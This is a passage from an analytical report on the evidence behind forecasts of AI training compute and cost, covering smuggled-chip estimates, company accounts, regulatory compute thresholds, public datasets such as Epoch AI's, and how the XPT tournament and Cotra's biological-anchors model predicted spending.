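Epoch AI discounts these allegations for exaggeration and for chips that never arrived, then scales up the result to account for undetected smuggling. It puts the detection rate at 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median of this first estimate, 530,000 H100-equivalents, implies that about 130,000 were both detected and delivered. With the same 130,000, the total would be about 160,000 if the detection rate were 80%, and 1.3 million if it were 10%. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80% for the detection rate, but a note gives 10 to 60%.

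The second estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on the first. This narrows the interval, and its lower end of 290,000 is above the lower end of either estimate. The narrowing makes sense if the errors are independent, but some of the same cases appear in both estimates, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published interval.

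Other estimates are similar but not fully independent. In CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI built its market model on that work. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk also built on it and reached a cumulative total of 452,000 H100-equivalents.

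Trade statistics provide a more independent test. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If smuggled AI servers explain the whole gap, and they cost as much per unit of computing power as those in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the gap represents roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100-equivalents. That amount is plausible for a single route and makes totals near the bottom of Epoch AI's range less likely.

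This uncertainty has little effect on a forecast of world capacity, because 660,000 is only about 3% of the total, but it has a large effect on a forecast about China. By Epoch AI's figures, China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. Smuggled chips would then make up 19% of its computing power at the low end of the range and 57% at the high end.

In April 2026, Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its data on chip owners and removed about a million H100-equivalents, or 5% of the world total, that it had counted twice for the cloud company Oracle (*Changelog*, 2026). Anyone who compares versions from before and after that month could mistake these corrections for changes in the market.

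### Company accounts

Company accounts report spending directly, whereas chip and power data have to be converted into money. The Chinese developers Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and MiniMax published prospectuses before they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. A prospectus contains audited accounts, and a company is legally liable for false statements in it, so it is better evidence than a leak to the press. Both prospectuses disclose what the companies spent on computing for research and development. Neither gives the cost of a final training run, so Denain and Wu had to estimate it separately.

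OpenAI and Anthropic appear not to have published a prospectus by early October 2026, so outsiders know less about their spending. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) tracks how much computing capacity the leading developers use. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains that the estimates include rented capacity because some developers rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. The estimates cover both research and answering users, so they don't show how much OpenAI used for training. The estimate of Anthropic's quarterly spending, nearly $10 billion, also combines both uses.

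Yearly compute spending is a poor guide to the cost of one model, even when it excludes the cost of serving users. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Counting all of it as the cost of GPT-4.5, the largest model OpenAI is known to have trained that year, would give 13 times the $390 million estimated from cloud rental prices. Denain and Wu estimate that only about $480 million of the $5 billion went to final training runs, and that amount covers more than one model.

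Accounting rules could also lead two companies that train identical models to report very different spending for the same year. A developer that rents chips records the rent as an expense straight away, while one that buys them records a large investment and spreads the cost over several years. A training run can also begin in one financial year and end in the next.

The accounts of the largest technology companies are even harder to connect to individual models. Capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. This comparison is useful for forecasting spending because it shows whether the industry can keep paying for growth. It can't show what Google paid to train a particular Gemini model, since capital spending includes buildings and much of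 the hardware is for cloud customers.

### Reports that the law requires

Legislators have started to use training compute to decide which models to regulate. This doesn't mean that developers have to publish it.

| Rule | Threshold | What developers report | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, documentation | All general-purpose models, with an exemption for some open-source ones | Training compute, training time and energy use, among other details | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | None of these figures |
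| EU AI Act, notification | 10²⁵ FLOP | That a model has reached the threshold or will reach it | European Commission, within two weeks | A list of models that the Commission must publish |
| US Executive Order 14110, revoked in January 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Training activities, protection of the model, safety test results | US Department of Commerce | Nothing |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | A report on each new model; serious incidents; from large developers, also a safety framework | The public; incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Model reports and frameworks, with no duty to state compute |
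| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | From large developers, a safety framework and serious incidents | The public; incidents go to a state office | Frameworks, with no duty to state compute |

Only the EU currently requires developers to record a compute figure for regulators. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission accepts both the hardware method and the counting method. Developers may use any approach they judge accurate to within 30%. This margin is much stricter than the factor of three allowed in Epoch AI's best confidence class, but developers have records that outsiders lack.

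The guidelines also define training compute more broadly than many public estimates do. Developers must count the compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data as well as for the main run. In the earlier example, reinforcement learning added 58% to a model's compute. At that ratio, a model that took 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain would cross the EU threshold, but an estimate covering only pretraining would put it well below. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for it as a provider if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training.

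The American order would have given the government a running record of the largest models, and also covered owners of very large computing clusters. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, before the Commerce Department had finalised a rule for regular reports. The state laws that followed use compute mainly to define who must comply. If a developer publishes a report on a "frontier model" under SB 53, readers can infer that the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but not how many more.

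### How many models will cross the thresholds

These thresholds are fixed, so more models exceed them each year as training compute grows. Two forecasts from spring 2025 used Epoch AI's public database to estimate how many.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) starts with the total compute available for AI. The database showed training compute growing 6.3-fold a year between 2017 and 2023, while a forecast based on chip supply had total AI compute growing 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning averaged the two rates, giving the second three times as much weight, and got 4.1-fold annual growth. They then assumed that 40% of the compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

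They divided this compute among models according to past patterns. In 2023, models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest that year, accounted for about 90% of the total. They expected 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP (45 to 148). As of April 2025, about 30 models had passed the lower threshold and two had passed the higher one.

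Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) began with the largest training run instead. It projected hardware spending, price-performance and training length, then sampled other models from the historical distribution of compute below the largest run. Its median forecast was about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. A conservative scenario, in which spending levels off, gave 61 by 2030, and an aggressive one gave 528. Epoch AI had lowered its spending assumptions after finding that the original ones implied an unreasonable demand for electricity.

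If growth is steady between Epoch AI's two dates, its median forecast for the end of 2028 would be about 120 models, which is within Kumar and Manning's interval. But both forecasts rely on the same database, so their agreement is little evidence that the data are good. The database covers mainly notable models, such as highly cited or widely used ones, and only some of these have compute estimates (44 of 70 in 2023). Coverage is also worse for smaller models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that probably exceeded 10²³ FLOP but classed only 156 as notable. Forecasts for low compute thresholds will therefore tend to be too low.

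Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold set relative to the largest training run. They projected that 14 to 16 models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest run from 2025 to 2028. A regulator with a fixed budget might prefer such a rule, but it would need a reliable figure for the largest run's compute, and none is currently public.

That gap also makes the forecasts hard to check. Epoch AI's forecast counts models whose compute outsiders can estimate, so it could seem too high only because developers disclosed less. The Commission's list could provide a better count above 10²⁵ FLOP, but only for models on the EU market. It would also include models that cross that threshold only through fine-tuning or synthetic data, so even a complete list wouldn't measure exactly what either forecast predicted.

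## Who has collected the data

Kumar and Manning based their forecasts on the same public database that Epoch AI used for its own, because researchers have few others. Over roughly the past decade, at least five projects have collected data on AI progress or on the computing behind it. Most have stopped growing, and Epoch AI's database now includes parts of several.

### Early collections

AI Impacts keeps its surveys of computing prices on a public wiki, which also has sections on AI timelines and trends in performance. The wiki consists of articles on separate questions, not one table with fixed fields. Its article on the 2017 trend in computing costs is still online, but a forecaster needs another source for chips released after 2017.

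In 2017, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, tried to collect data on AI as a whole to learn which kinds of AI raised legal, political or safety issues that EFF should start working on. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) sorts the data into problems, metrics and measurements. For example, translation is a problem, a standard English-to-French test is a metric, and one system's score on that test is a measurement. The paper merges eight existing collections, including a Swedish association's history of computer chess and a study of algorithms by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, and adds results from research papers. The Open Philanthropy Project, a large US funder, supported the work.

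EFF's collection recorded how well AI systems performed, but not how much computing power they used or what it cost. InfoQ (2017), a software news site, reported that EFF hoped to make the collection a self-sustaining community effort. EFF's *AI metrics*, the GitHub copy, invites volunteers to add missing tests and results. But updates stopped in 2017, and EFF now keeps the page as an archive with a warning that it is out of date. Data Skeptic's *Progress in AI*, a 2018 post, still recommended it as the dataset to use for forecasting AI trends.

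A group led by Neil Thompson at MIT collected data on computing power for *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020). They searched 1,058 papers on five tasks, including image classification and machine translation, but many gave no details about computing. The group also looked at speech recognition and two other image tests, but too few papers reported enough data to analyze.

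Where they could, Thompson and colleagues recorded the operations in a single pass through the network. They could calculate a second measure, the hardware method without the utilization factor, for more papers. This measure would give 2.5 times the actual training compute for a run at 40% utilization.

The group put its data on a website called Computer Progress in 2021. According to InfoQ's *MIT Researchers Investigate Deep Learning's Computational Burden* (2021), the site linked to the source papers and asked researchers to submit their own results. Computer Progress is still online and lists no funder on its front page.

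### Papers With Code and its closure

Papers With Code was much larger. It ranked AI models by their scores on thousands of tests and linked research papers to their software. Meta bought it from its founders, Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor, in December 2019 and promised that it would "remain a neutral, open and free resource".

Meta closed the website Papers with Code without notice on 24 and 25 July 2025, according to *Papers with Code* (2026), a history by Codesota, which hopes to replace the site. Users first saw error messages, and within days the address led to a list of trending papers on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By Codesota's count, the closure took 9,327 rankings, 79,817 links between papers and code, and 5,628 dataset entries offline.

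Volunteers had saved much of the data. Coursera reports that the raw files remain on GitHub, last updated on 8 September 2025, and that a copy on Hugging Face has them in six tables. Neither copy includes results after July 2025. Niels, an engineer at Hugging Face, is trying to revive the site with AI agents that read papers and fill in the rankings. He checks the results himself and has so far covered only prominent papers, so his version is far from a full replacement.

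The closure of Papers With Code has little direct effect on compute data, because the site mainly recorded test scores. But researchers also used it to decide which models to include in a compute dataset. Sevilla and colleagues used it to choose their milestone systems, and one of their criteria was an important advance in performance. Without a central ranking, finding the best model for a less popular task takes more work.

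### From a volunteer spreadsheet to Epoch AI

Epoch AI's model database began as a volunteer project. In 2021, Jaime Sevilla and two colleagues published a table of parameter counts for AI systems going back to 1952. They asked for helpers to attend weekly meetings, read assigned papers and enter the figures in a spreadsheet.

The project then added training compute. The dataset Sevilla and colleagues published in 2022 was much larger than the earlier lists from OpenAI and Lyzhov. With permission, the team took some of its data from three other collections: Computer Progress, the AI Tracker, and the Akronomicon, in which the company LightOn ranked large models.

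Computer Progress, in turn, now displays the dataset of Sevilla and colleagues next to its own work. The version it displays includes PaLM 2 and GPT-4, both from 2023. A researcher who checks one collection against the other may therefore, in some cases, be comparing two copies of the same figure.

Epoch AI's 2022 spreadsheet, *Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning*, credits 20 employees and collaborators. Epoch AI replaced the spreadsheet with an online database in January 2024 and opened a public data hub that June, with data on more than 800 notable models and more than 180 large-scale models (those trained with at least 10²³ FLOP).

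Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, supported EFF's project and later paid for Sevilla's work on the 2022 paper. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $47.8 million in grants from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and October 2026, nearly half of it in a single grant in October 2026. The funder provided about 96% of the money from donations with a stated amount. One of its grants, for $2.7 million, pays for the public data-centre tracker.

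Epoch AI also does contract work for companies whose models it records, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It considers editorial independence when it chooses partners, and most of the listed work for these companies concerns tests of AI models, not compute estimates. It also holds semiconductor and AI stocks as part of a diversified portfolio. These financial ties are relevant to anyone who relies on Epoch AI's estimates for closed models, though they don't show that the data are biased.

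### Which models get in

A model can enter the database if it includes a learning component, someone has trained it, and reliable documents confirm that it exists. SNARC, a learning machine from the early 1950s, qualifies without a paper of its own because other sources confirm that it existed. A theoretical work on the same kind of machine does not qualify, despite its historical importance.

Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it meets any one of several criteria, which have changed over time. The table compares the criteria in the 2022 paper with those in Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* (last edited in February 2024) and *Inclusion* (which describes the database as of June 2026).

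| Criterion | 2022 paper | Early 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Over 1,000 | Over 1,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Training cost | None | None | Over $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model if that is higher |
| Use | Deployment in a notable setting | Significant use | Over one million monthly users |
| Performance | Important advance | Improvement on a recognised test | Best model at the time for a task of genuine interest |
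| History | Historical importance | Historical relevance | Historical significance |
| Judgement | Subjective choice for models since 2020 | No separate rule | Staff may add equally notable models |

The higher citation threshold favours older models, because papers take years to collect 5,000 citations. A modest university model from 2022 with 2,000 citations would have qualified under the old rule but must now meet another criterion. The cost criterion adds only expensive models. Together, these changes can raise the typical compute of recent notable models even if developers train no larger models.

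Suppose the list for one year has ten models trained with 10²¹ FLOP and ten with 10²⁴. Their geometric mean is about 3 × 10²² FLOP. If the stricter citation rule removes five of the smaller models, the mean rises to 10²³. If the list for five years earlier stays the same, the yearly growth factor between the two dates is 26% higher.

Sevilla and colleagues expected that adding less-cited papers evenly across all periods would lower the trend line without changing its slope. But less-cited papers are easier to find for recent years than for earlier decades, so a larger sample could also change the slope.

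The cost threshold also rises with the cost of the most expensive model. When that was GPT-4, at about $40 million, 1% of its cost was $400,000, so the $1 million minimum applied. With the record at about $400 million, the threshold is $4 million. A $2 million model could therefore have counted as notable under the first threshold but not the second.

A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by choosing models from a single download with one fixed rule. Epoch AI's frontier subset suits this because its only criterion is a model's compute rank at release. The notable subset is more useful for studying the wider field, but growth rates from different editions may not be comparable.

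### Coverage and revisions

The database had 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, including many that aren't notable. Just over half, 1,801, are language models developed since 2018. Only 131 are language models from 2010 to 2018. That is about 16 a year in the earlier period and more than 200 a year since, but Epoch AI searched the later years more thoroughly, so the counts exaggerate how much the rate of releases increased.

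Vision models are the next best covered, with 536 since 2018 and 152 from 2010 to 2017. Specialised fields such as audio generation probably have worse coverage.

Only 215 models date from before 2010, an average of fewer than four a year since the early 1950s. Epoch AI took them mainly from textbooks and reviews, without a systematic search. Such sources tend to describe systems that later researchers considered important, so a trend based on them may not reflect what was typical at the time. Sevilla and colleagues also noted that their original dataset favoured work in academic publications and in English.

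Epoch AI aims to add major releases such as GPT-4 to its data within days, but less prominent models can take months. The most recent months will therefore contain mostly famous models, which tend to use more compute. A trend line that runs up to the download date can look too steep until the smaller models are added, so it is safer to leave out the last few months.

Outsiders can suggest models, and the 2024 guide mentions payments for finding missing ones. A database manager reviews each submission for missing fields and implausible values but doesn't have to repeat every calculation. Contributors record their reasoning and sources in notes so others can check individual estimates. Sevilla and colleagues had received few corrections by early 2022, which could mean that the estimates were sound or that few people had checked them.

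Anyone can download the data as a file that Epoch AI updates daily. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), users may copy and redistribute it under a Creative Commons licence if they credit the source. Because the file changes, a researcher who wants others to be able to reproduce a result should save a copy and record its date.

Epoch AI's changelog for the model database has only three entries, from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025. None mentions the new citation threshold or the cost criterion, and none records changes to individual compute estimates. The changelog for Epoch AI's chip data is much more informative and explains corrections, such as the removal of Oracle chips that had been counted twice.

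One of the three entries records that Epoch AI redefined its confidence labels as 90% intervals in June 2024. Before that, "Confident" meant that the developer or another relevant source had reported all the inputs to an estimate and that Epoch AI had made no significant assumptions. The same label therefore doesn't necessarily indicate the same accuracy in files from 2023 and 2025.

### One origin behind several charts

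Forecasters often take figures from Stanford HAI's AI Index or from Our World in Data instead of downloading a database. Both publishers rely on Epoch AI for data on training compute and cost. The AI Index has compiled data from many sources since its first edition, *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), which covered research activity, investment and technical performance.

| Chart | Data behind it | Original inputs |
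|---|---|---|
| AI Index, training compute | Epoch AI's model database | Developers' papers and Epoch AI's estimates |
| AI Index, training cost | Cloud-price estimates by Cottier and colleagues | Chip-hours based on Epoch AI's database; cloud price lists |
| Our World in Data, training compute | Epoch AI's model database | Developers' papers and Epoch AI's estimates |
| Our World in Data, training cost | Estimates by Cottier and colleagues | Chip-hours based on Epoch AI's database; hardware or rental prices |

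Epoch AI publicly lists a joint project with the AI Index on the cost of AI development in 2024 and 2025. In its 2024 guide, it also includes an Our World in Data article on the history of AI among the works that use the database. Our World in Data's cost table has the same title as the paper by Cottier and colleagues.

If Epoch AI overestimates a model's training compute threefold, the error will appear in both publishers' compute charts and in any cost estimate that derives chip-hours from that figure. A forecaster who finds the same value in all three places still has only one independent estimate.

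Charts based on the same research can also differ. Cottier and colleagues published estimates under several definitions of cost, but Our World in Data's 64-row cost table has a single cost column, labelled only as adjusted for inflation. Without the accompanying notes, a reader can't tell which definition the column uses. A difference between this table and the AI Index, which started from the same research, may come from the definition of cost.

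### What is easy to find and what is still scattered

When Epoch AI first launched a dashboard of trends, it said the data had been spread across many papers or had required expertise to gather. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) now shows growth in model capabilities, training compute and the capacity of newly sold chips on one page. Epoch AI also provides specifications for the main AI chips, compute estimates for language models since 2018 and chip sales since 2022. Epoch AI (2026) reports raising more than ten million dollars in 2025, so it can pay staff to maintain these collections, while EFF had hoped that volunteers would take over.

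Many closed models still lack a compute figure, and other data remain scattered. Older hardware prices are spread across Nordhaus's workbook, McCallum's list and AI Impacts' articles. Test scores are harder to find in one place since Papers With Code closed, especially for less popular tasks. Models from before 2010 and models in specialised fields also need more systematic searches.

Cost data are the most scattered. The study by Cottier and colleagues stops at the end of 2023. For newer models, a forecaster has to combine separate estimates of the final training run with rental prices, press reports and the accounts of the few developers that publish them.

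## How experts and superforecasters predicted compute and cost

In 2022, when forecasters had even less information about training costs than they have now, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some also forecast the price of computing and the cost of the largest training run. The superforecasters' median estimate of that cost for 2024 was about a tenth of what outsiders now think developers spent. An older forecast by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy was too high, but much closer.

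### Cotra's model and its inputs

Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" starts from the compute that developers would need to train an economy-transforming AI system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knows this number, so she took reference points from biology. They include the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, the computation that took place over the whole of evolution, and the amount of information in the human genome. All of them depend on an estimate of the brain's speed in FLOP/s. Cotra combined them into a probability distribution, and her model calculates how likely developers are to be able to afford that much compute in a given year, which requires:

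*compute needed with 2020 methods ÷ improvement in algorithms since 2020 ≤ spending on one run × FLOP per dollar*

With her best-guess inputs, the probability was about 46% by 2050. She gave 2050 as her own median date for transformative AI, then moved it to 2040 in August 2022.

Cotra assumed that a company would spend $1 billion on a single training run by 2025, which required spending to double about every six months. She based her 2040 estimate on how much money a company could raise. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and she thought a large technology company might borrow 10 to 50% of its market value for a project this promising. A company could then fund a project of several hundred billion dollars and spend about $100 billion of it on the final training run. Going from $1 billion to $100 billion in 15 years means doubling a little faster than every two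 and a half years. She assumed that spending would eventually reach 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a limit she chose with the Manhattan and Apollo projects in mind, and then grow only as fast as that economy.

She first estimated that hardware in 2025 would provide 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, based on the rental price of Nvidia's V100. In 2022 she raised the estimate to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ for three reasons. The newer A100 offered two to three times as much computation per dollar, big companies paid only a half to a third of the rental price she had used, and utilization had risen from about a third to perhaps a half. Together these corrections imply an increase by a factor of 6 to 13.5, and she raised her estimate by a factor of 9.5. All three concern prices and chips at the time of writing, so even a careful forecaster could conclude that her starting value was off by an order of magnitude.

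Cotra expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years. She considered her hardware forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" of all her estimates, because she hadn't consulted hardware experts or the industry's own forecasts. She spent even less time on forecasting algorithmic progress. She started from a study of six image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, because she reasoned that researchers can optimise directly for a narrow test but not for a system that nobody has built.

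### What the tournament's participants forecast

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022. It had four stages and rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The participants were superforecasters, who had accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments, and experts on risks to humanity. Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but some other accounts swap the two numbers.

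The mix-up hardly matters for compute, because few people answered the compute questions. Hadshar reports that 31 or 32 superforecasters and 14 to 21 experts answered each one. Only five or six of the experts specialised in AI, so most of the "expert" compute forecasts came from people in other fields, such as biosecurity, nuclear weapons or climate change.

Participants forecast the lowest price of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, and spending on compute in the largest AI experiment by those dates. They also forecast how much less compute developers would need to match AlexNet by 2024 and 2030. For each date, they gave a median and four other percentiles.

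Hadshar converted the answers into inputs for Cotra's model. The bracketed ranges in the table run from the group's median 5th percentile to its median 95th percentile, so they don't show the most extreme individual forecasts.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later or better data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ for 2025, revised to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7 × 10¹⁷ for 2024 (3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸) | About 7 × 10¹⁷ on an H100 rented in 2024 |
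| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years (2.6 to 7.5) | 1.7 to 2.6 years in recent chip series |
| Most expensive run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 ($10 to 70 million) | About $390 million for GPT-4.5 |
| Time for spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years (6.7 to 11.2) | About 10 months between 2015 and 2023 |
| Time for the compute needed for a fixed result to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years (1.5 to 3.4) | About 9 months, in Epoch AI's estimate from 2022 |

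The two sets of forecasts aren't exactly comparable. Cotra allowed for the discounts that large buyers get, while the tournament's price question specified retail prices. Her forecast of algorithmic progress is for a transformative system and runs to 2100, while the superforecasters' is for image classification and runs to 2030. When Hadshar slowed the superforecasters' rate of algorithmic progress to account for this difference, the model's output barely changed.

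### Which forecasts came closer

The forecasts differed most on spending. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, trained in 2024, cost about $390 million to train at cloud rental prices. That is 11 times the superforecasters' median for the end of that year and more than five times the top of their range. It also exceeds the roughly $300 million that their median implies for 2050. Cotra's forecast of $1 billion was 2.6 times too high, or slightly more after adjusting for inflation, because she used 2020 dollars.

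The 8.4-year doubling time in the table is an average over 26 years. Superforecasters gave a median of about $100 million for the largest run of 2030, so they expected spending to double every four years until then and about every 13 years afterwards. At that rate, the largest run of 2040 would cost about $170 million, while Cotra forecast $100 billion. Their forecasts of FLOP per dollar for 2040 differ from her revised ones by a factor of only about 23. The larger gap in spending fits Hadshar's finding that spending growth was the largest single cause of the difference in the model's results.

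How accurate the hardware price forecasts look depends on how one measures prices. In July 2023, Hadshar judged that both forecasts of FLOP per dollar were too low and that Cotra's revised one was closer. That comparison used Epoch AI's estimate at the time, about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar. An H100 bought for $30,000 would have to run at peak speed for about four years to match that estimate, and no training run gets close to peak speed.

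Rental prices give a more realistic test. In 2024 an H100 rented for about $2 an hour, and Meta's chips averaged 400 trillion FLOP/s when training Llama 3 405B, so a dollar bought 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. This almost equals the superforecasters' median for that year, while Cotra's revised figure for 2025 is about five times as high. The superforecasters may have been lucky, since converting a chip's retail price into FLOP per dollar requires assuming how long the chip will last. They still seem to have predicted hardware much better than Hadshar could tell in 2023.

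Multiplying the superforecasters' medians for spending and FLOP per dollar gives a largest run of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2024, but Meta had already used 3.8 × 10²⁵ on Llama 3 405B. Cotra's original inputs give 4 × 10²⁶ for 2025, close to Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶, partly because her errors cancelled out. Her spending was too high and her FLOP per dollar somewhat too low. Her revised figure for FLOP per dollar would have given 3.8 × 10²⁷, nearly eight times too much. Correcting only one of two offsetting errors can therefore make a compute forecast worse.

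### What the differences do to AI timelines

Hadshar put the superforecasters' medians into Cotra's model and left her other assumptions unchanged. The probability that developers can afford the necessary compute by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, and the median date moved from 2050 to around 2090. Replacing the medians with the two ends of the superforecasters' ranges gave probabilities of 7% and 32% by 2050. The most optimistic expert inputs gave about 51%, the only result above Cotra's 46%.

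These dates depend on Cotra's distribution for how much compute transformative AI needs. If it needs far less than she thought, even the superforecasters' spending path would allow it very soon, so it would matter little which spending forecast is right.

The adjusted results also don't represent what superforecasters believed. With their inputs, the model gives a probability of about 35% that transformative AI arrives by 2070. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability for the same date was 3.75%, with transformative AI defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. They must have also rejected other parts of the model, so better compute data alone might not have changed their minds about AI's future.

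Other models can use the same forecasts. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts of spending and algorithms with the assumptions in a timeline model from Epoch AI. If researchers used the tournament's 2024 spending median in that model, its spending input would have the same tenfold error.

### The reasons forecasters gave

The teams' written summaries describe two ways of forecasting spending. People with low forecasts multiplied the cost of current projects by a modest factor. People with high forecasts followed Cotra's approach, looking at company budgets or the cost of past megaprojects and assuming that spending would rise quickly towards those levels.

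Several forecasters thought spending had stalled and predicted that the stall would continue, but it was already ending. One team wrote that training costs had been stuck at about $10 million for a few years. Another noted that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, far less than Lyzhov had calculated for a run that stayed on OpenAI's compute trend.

A shortage of training text was another reason to expect smaller training runs. DeepMind had recently shown with its Chinchilla model that developers had been building models too large for their training data. One team concluded that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. But developers can also keep the model large and find more data, as Meta later did with Llama 3 405B, and this raises training compute.

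Forecasters also expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to offset the growth of models, perhaps leading to a plateau after 2030. Some pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or suspected that laboratories had been spending for prestige. Others doubted that a training run would last more than a few months, and thought this might limit its cost. As reasons for higher costs, teams mentioned competition between rich companies, growing revenue from AI and a possible national project.

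Some forecasters also cited the possibility of secret experiments as a reason for low forecasts. This is a poor reason, because the question also covered unreleased models, and a panel of experts would decide the answer if no authoritative source existed. Cotra instead raised her spending estimates because she thought the largest unreleased runs might already be two to eight times as large as published ones. Multiplying the superforecasters' median by two to eight gives $70 million to $280 million, which is still below GPT-4.5's estimated cost.

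The organisers supplied an outdated Wikipedia article for the price question. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data, and that many had relied on this article alone. As a result, most of them predicted prices that were worse than those already available to buyers. The team thought the difference in sources fully explained the spread in its forecasts for 2024.

The source behind the algorithm question was also rarely updated. One team looked instead at the Papers With Code ranking for ImageNet and found newer models that needed much less arithmetic, but recognised that this might not be a good guide to training compute.

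### Discussion moved the experts down

The experts initially forecast a much higher cost for the most expensive training run than the superforecasters did. After discussion, the experts lowered their forecasts considerably and the superforecasters raised theirs a little. The experts' final forecasts were still closer than the superforecasters' to Cotra's forecast, and therefore to the actual cost, but the discussion had made them less accurate.

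The tournament's main result was different. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views on the risks themselves. Experts did change their forecasts of the cost of a training run, possibly because most of those answering the compute questions weren't AI specialists and had weaker opinions.

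### What the accuracy study scored

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on these questions and both underestimated progress in AI. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse than either group.

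The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025), gives AI results on four tests, which cover competition mathematics, general knowledge, reading long texts and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the results that AI systems achieved a 9.7% probability, and experts in the field had given them 24.6%. The largest surprise was a gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability and experts 8.6%.

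The summary also mentions other indicators of AI progress but reports no score for compute prices or spending. Scoring the spending question will require outside estimates, because OpenAI hasn't published what GPT-4.5 cost. Even with the uncertainty in those estimates, the superforecasters' median is probably too low, since the low end of the estimate for GPT-4.5 is about $200 million.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate, but it didn't clearly beat trend extrapolation. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events or slow changes. AI spending fits neither description. A no-change forecast of it would have been worse than the superforecasters' forecast, and the result of extrapolation depends on which trend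 one chooses.

The study found almost no correlation between accuracy on these short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a similar result from a later project in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In that project, 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. Their risk estimates were about 25 percentage points apart, and they expected even the most informative short-term question to close only about one point of that gap. Accurate compute data may therefore improve forecasts of compute without reducing disagreement about what AI will do.

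### Why the spending forecasts were so low

Missing data explains part of the error. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 but released it in March 2023, more than four months after the tournament stopped taking forecasts. Epoch AI's early estimate of its training cost was $50 million. Training costs had therefore probably passed the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of 2024 before the tournament ended, and no participant could have looked this up.

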